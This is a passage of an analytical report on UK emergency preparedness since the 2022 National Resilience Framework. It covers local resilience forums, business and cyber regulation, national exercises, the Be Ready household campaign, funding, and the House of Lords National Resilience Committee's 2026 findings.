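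These documents are not always reliable, even as lists of activities. In the foreword to the 2026 progress report, Eagle included "publishing a Transport Resilience Strategy" among the actions already taken, but elsewhere in the report the UK Government said it would publish the strategy later in 2026. It also promised to hold the "inaugural meeting" of the UK Resilience Forum that autumn, although Dowden had told the Commons in 2023 that he regularly chaired a body of the same name. The government may have meant a redesigned forum, but the entry on it does not explain what happened to the old one.

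The government now has better evidence of its performance. In 2026 officials assessed 23 capabilities that the country would need in an emergency, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged their conclusions. The government described this as an internal assessment and said it was addressing the "systemic findings", but did not say what they were. Publishing the full results could expose weaknesses to an enemy, but ministers could tell Parliament how many of the 23 capabilities met the required standard, or whether that number had risen, without naming the weak ones.

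### What CLTR still wanted

CLTR called the 2023 update "a significant step forward" in its *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023). It welcomed the return of national exercises, the published lessons from past emergencies, the planned survey and Britain's work with other countries. It also liked two new programmes, one to bring outside experts into the risk assessment and one to clarify who was responsible for the most catastrophic risks.

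The think tank CLTR still saw an important gap in the assessment and wanted officials to examine the country's vulnerabilities to acute risks, as they were already doing for chronic ones. It also asked them to score chronic risks, look further ahead and identify where the country needed to do more. The government has since built a tool that estimates how many people would suffer disproportionately from some acute risks, and officials tested it during the pandemic exercise. The tool meets only part of the first request, because a country's vulnerabilities also include weak supply chains and ageing infrastructure.

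CLTR also repeated its call for a government Chief Risk Officer. It proposed a National Resilience Institute, set up by law, in which outside experts would review the country's preparedness and report to Parliament. CLTR modelled the institute on the Climate Change Committee, the independent body that monitors the government's progress on emissions and adaptation. The government has since promised expert panels, but the Cabinet Office itself convenes them.

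## What came of the promises to local bodies, businesses and households?

The government has kept most of the promises it could fulfil with a pilot, a course, an exercise or a website. It has put off most of the decisions that would need a new law or permanent funding, including those on the legal status of local forums and resilience standards for businesses.

### From the Framework to the Action Plan

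Labour's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 replaced the Framework but kept much of it. Ministers still plan for every kind of emergency, leave each risk with a lead department, and expect businesses, charities and households to share the work. The plan has three objectives instead of the Framework's six themes: to keep assessing how resilient the country is, help the whole of society prepare, and strengthen the public bodies that deal with emergencies.

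Ministers also want to deliver the plan's objectives in the current Parliament, which must end by 2029, whereas the Framework ran to 2030. They put more emphasis on the people an emergency would hurt most, and later added a Home Defence Programme to prepare for the effects of war.

In July 2026 the UK Government published its first Implementation Report on the plan. The report tracked progress on the three objectives but not on the Framework's 25 actions. It is therefore hard to tell whether ministers have dropped some of the promises due by 2030 or just not started on them.

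### Local resilience forums

In the Framework, ministers promised to pilot reforms of the local forums by 2025 and to reform them across England by 2030. The pilot began in April 2025 in five "trailblazer" areas: Cumbria, Greater Manchester, London, Northumbria and Suffolk. Each area gets a chief resilience officer to lead its preparations, and its elected leaders get a clearer role in overseeing them. The security minister, Angela Eagle, wrote in the foreword to the Implementation Report that the government had introduced five of these officers, but the report later says that recruitment of the last one was still under way.

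The five areas shared £2.5 million at first, with another £3.5 million for 2026/27. Zainab Agha, who runs the housing ministry's work with the forums, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee on 9 July 2026 that the ministry had committed £30 million over three years. Of this, £21 million is for the core work of all 38 forums and about £9 million is for the trailblazers.

The core funding comes to about £180,000 a year for each forum, slightly less than the £190,000 agreed in 2021, even before inflation. If the five trailblazers testing the reforms share their £9 million equally, each will get about £600,000 a year. Giving the same amount to the other 33 areas would cost about £20 million a year, almost three times the core budget for all of England.

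The forums' preparedness is also hard to judge. When a peer asked Agha how prepared they were, she listed the ways the ministry checks. Forums assess themselves twice a year, and since September 2024 officials have also examined local capabilities for emergencies such as floods, fuel shortages and cyber attacks. The government piloted peer review in spring 2026, following a recommendation from the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, and planned to launch it fully that autumn.

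The main dispute is about the forums' legal status. The Civil Contingencies Act places duties on a forum's members, such as the council and the police, rather than on the forum itself. The Lords committee wants to put forums on a statutory footing, with clear responsibilities and reliable funding. Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office argued against this before the House of Lords National Resilience Committee on 16 July. He said each member already knows what the law requires of it, and if Parliament created a new local body, the members would pass their responsibilities to it. A council might stop looking for emergency shelters, for example, because it thought that was the forum's job.

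That is a real risk, but the present system has a similar weakness. If every member answers only for its own part, nobody has to answer for the whole plan. Parliament could give forums a right to funding and information without moving the existing duties. The chief resilience officers may also show whether one person can take charge of an area's preparations without the members doing less.

Ministers have not settled the role of elected leaders either. In February 2026 Baroness Taylor of Stevenage, answering for the housing ministry, said there were no plans for council leaders or mayors to sit on the forums (Parallel Parliament's *Local Resilience Forums* (2026)). By July the government had committed to giving mayors a formal role and was considering whether to make them responders under the Act. Its review of the Act, due to report in March 2027, will help it decide.

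Forum boundaries may also change, because they follow police boundaries and ministers plan to reduce the number of police forces while reorganising councils. The Thames Valley forum already has to bring together one police force, three fire services and 14 councils.

Charities have also seen new guidance and delayed legislation. In July 2025 the government consulted on a legal duty for the main emergency responders to form partnerships with voluntary, community and faith groups. In December, after reading the replies, it decided to do more analysis and consider options that would not need a law. It is also offering up to £2.5 million over two and a half years to help charities in England organise for emergencies.

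### Businesses and critical infrastructure

The Framework promised businesses better guidance, private-sector standards, common standards for critical infrastructure and a review of regulation, all by 2030. The Implementation Report described new advice services and strategies for particular sectors, but no general resilience standards for companies. The UK Government planned to test a cyber resilience index across critical infrastructure in 2026. The index would measure how well protected operators are, but would not in itself require them to do anything.

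Eagle told the Lords committee that the government gives small firms advice, gives large firms information about risks, and regulates critical infrastructure. Hargreaves called the approach "advice rather than mandation". On cyber security, for instance, officials ask firms to take basic steps such as using firewalls, controlling who can log in and keeping software up to date. Hargreaves said that firms that do this are far less likely to make insurance claims, but that many choose not to.

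Baroness Paul of Shepherd's Bush, a committee member, objected that taxpayers may end up paying for those choices if the government has to rescue a company with loans. A cyber attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had stopped all production and, according to Eagle, affected national output. Hargreaves said that businesses became much more interested in resilience after that attack and another on the retailer Marks & Spencer. He was explaining how attitudes change, but his account also suggests that years of advice had not been enough.

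The government is extending regulation in one area, through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Lords committee thought the bill would set useful minimum requirements but was too narrow, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). At the July hearing, one of its members cited evidence the committee had received that the bill would not have covered Jaguar Land Rover or Marks & Spencer. In October the House of Lords defeated the government twice on the bill, voting for regular reviews of the law and a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security.

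Hargreaves is also looking at two possible gaps in the Civil Contingencies Act. Some critical infrastructure is unregulated, and a company can make a sensible commercial decision that contributes to an emergency for others. For example, a chemicals firm might close an unprofitable plant even though food producers depend on its carbon dioxide. He compared this to pollution, which the law already limits because it harms other people.

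The government has made more progress in understanding where shortages could arise. It now has a map of critical infrastructure that shows who owns each site and what it depends on, and a Supply Chains Centre in the business department. Hargreaves said that on the day war broke out in the Middle East, officials could explain its likely effects. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, some problems had taken time to emerge, even for the businesses concerned.

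### Training and exercises

The government promised to open a UK Resilience Academy by 2025. It was operating by December 2025, when it helped the Cabinet Office test the use of outside experts to examine emergency plans. The Academy is in North Yorkshire, as the old Emergency Planning College was, and mostly teaches technical courses to staff of local emergency services and businesses. It has also designed career pathways, which the Framework promised.

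The Cabinet Office trains civil servants and ministers separately. Its Crisis Management Excellence Programme has taught more than 4,500 civil servants since 2023, including over 155 from the two most senior grades.

Ministers had also promised to revive the National Exercising Programme by 2025. Pegasus, a pandemic exercise held in autumn 2025, ran over three main days and involved UK departments, the devolved governments and all 38 English forums. The British Red Cross and a partnership of emergency charities took part at national level, so officials could ask them directly what volunteers could do.

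The government said it used the initial findings in its Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of March 2026, and Agha told peers that Pegasus had strengthened the links between national and local bodies. But until the full report comes out, there is little public evidence of what went wrong.

In *Action stations*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, Driscoll (2026) recalls that the Treasury had only limited input into Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic, and that the business department did not know it was happening. The Cygnus report warned that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic, but the public saw it only after a leak during Covid-19. Almost no departments had followed even its advice to prepare for remote working. The government should therefore publish the problems found in Exercise Pegasus, who must fix each one, and by when.

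The next large exercise, in 2027, will rehearse the response to an attack on the UK. Officials are also rewriting the "War Books", the plans that set out what each department would do in a conflict.

### Finding vulnerable people

The Framework's measure of social vulnerability, also due by 2025, became the Risk Vulnerability Tool. It estimates how many people would suffer disproportionately in certain emergencies. In November 2025 the government gave departments new guidance on assessing those effects. Officials assess each type of emergency separately because different people are vulnerable in each. For example, someone who relies on an electric medical device is in danger during a long power cut but may be no worse off than anyone else during a water shortage.

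A department can use a national estimate to decide how much help to plan for, but local responders need to know who needs that help and where they live. Eagle, who represents Wallasey on the Wirral, said central government told the area that 8,000 or 9,000 residents would have to shield from Covid-19, when the real number was three or four times as high. She said local people knew more about who needed help, and set up kitchens to feed them.

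Agha said that local resilience forums still find it hard to keep information about vulnerable people because their members use incompatible computer systems and need agreements to share data. Some forums have built their own tools. Cumbria uses property data to find people who may need help, and forums in the south-west use mapping software. The Cabinet Office has published guidance on sharing data, but the Lords committee still recommended databases of vulnerable people.

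### Prepare and Be Ready

Oliver Dowden launched a website called Prepare in May 2024, ahead of the government's 2030 deadline for advising households. At the time, Reaction reported a survey that found only 15% of people had an emergency kit. In July 2026, Baroness Hunter of Auchenreoch said people had not heard of the site, and Eagle agreed.

On 22 October 2026 the government replaced Prepare with a three-year campaign called Be Ready. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared in an emergency* (2026) explains that if people who can look after themselves for three days do so, emergency services can concentrate on those who cannot. The government also wants people who may need extra help to join the Priority Services Register, a free list that energy and water companies use during disruption.

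Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) describes the campaign's checklist, which includes bottled water, food that keeps, a battery or wind-up radio, and cash in case card payments fail. More than 500 organisations have agreed to spread the advice, and the government plans radio and social media advertisements aimed at older people and families with young children. The Cabinet Office admitted that much of the advice was unchanged. Repeating it is reasonable if the main problem with Prepare was that few people knew about it.

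Critics called the launch "lacklustre", according to Politics Home's *Government Criticised Over 'Lacklustre' National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026). Driscoll wished the campaign well but noted that Sweden had sent its citizens a guide to crisis and war almost two years earlier. He also thought it would be hard to get people's attention, because the British expect a lot from the state but dislike it telling them what to do. He wrote that many people rolled their eyes when the government sent a nationwide phone alert about wildfires that August.

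The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *‘Be Ready’ won’t keep us safe. We need to ‘Protest and Survive’* (2026) compared the advice to "Protect and Survive", the government's 1980s campaign about nuclear attack. Bottled water would be little protection in a nuclear war, but it would be useful after a storm that cut off the taps for two days, which is much closer to the kind of emergency that "Be Ready" describes.

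There is also disagreement over whether to send every home a booklet about emergencies. The Lords committee wants a booklet and an emergency app in several languages, and the Conservatives were planning their own pamphlet in September, according to Politics Home's *Tories Draw Up Plans To Give Every Household Civilian Emergency Pamphlet* (2026). Eagle had ruled out a pamphlet in July, and reminded peers that people had ridiculed an earlier one about nuclear attack. But that ridicule is mainly a reason to write a better one. A booklet would reach people who never visit government websites, and they could still read it when the power and internet were down.

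### Who pays?

The Framework's promise to coordinate investment by 2030 depended on knowing what departments were spending. In the 2026 Implementation Report, ministers gave figures for individual programmes but no total. The known sums vary widely. In his July 2025 statement, published by Parallel Parliament (2025), Pat McFadden cited £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, more than 30 times what the local forums will receive over three years.

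Councils do much of the work in an emergency, and their budgets are under pressure. In *Restoring resilience*, Meg Hillier describes local government funding as "cut to the bone" and warns that this is putting national resilience at risk. She was writing about the work of the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending.

The Lords committee argued that preparation costs much less than recovery, and put the cost of recovering from cyber attacks alone at £14.7 billion a year. That figure does not show how much of the damage a given investment would prevent.

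### The Lords committee's report

On 16 November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded that the UK was "underprepared" and that the government "appears complacent". Its main complaint was that most plans deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, although several could happen at once or trigger one another. It also found dozens of committees, strategies and action plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected.

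The committee was also worried about supplies. The UK imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China, and the UK's last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. Nine retailers sell about 94.5% of the food bought in British supermarkets.

Besides the changes to local forums, household advice and cyber law, the National Resilience Committee and its full report recommended:

- a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a chief resilience officer at the highest civil service grade
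- an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister
- regional centres to connect national decisions with local responders
- a legal duty on companies and public bodies to test regularly how they would cope with a crisis
- more domestic production and larger reserves of essential supplies
- regular publication of how the UK performs against NATO's seven requirements for civil preparedness

Ministers had already argued against some of this in July. Eagle said that a minister who dealt only with resilience would be less effective, because the risks are connected and her own job also covered terrorism and serious crime. But a minister with urgent security work has less time for long-term planning. The postholder also changes often. Eagle had been in the job for only a month when she gave evidence, and Dan Jarvis was security minister by the time Be Ready launched in October.

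The government had a better answer on the danger of several emergencies at once. The Cabinet Office now shares responsibility for the most far-reaching risks, and officials are introducing a digital tool that helps planners see the combined effects of different emergencies. The committee was right that many plans still treat risks separately, but the government had started work on the problem.

Ministers and the committee disagreed more about supplies. When the chair, Baroness Coussins, welcomed what she took to be serious consideration of making antibiotics in Britain again, Eagle replied, "Well, I did not say that," and argued that if rich countries kept all the manufacturing for themselves, the rest of the world could struggle to get medicines. Hargreaves added that international supply chains can be cheaper and, in some emergencies, more reliable than domestic ones. Both points are compatible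 with larger reserves, which would protect the UK without relocating production.

On the day the report came out, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told Martin that the government would review it carefully. The spokesperson agreed that resilience needed action across government and society and said, "That is exactly what this government is doing", but did not accept or reject any of the recommendations.
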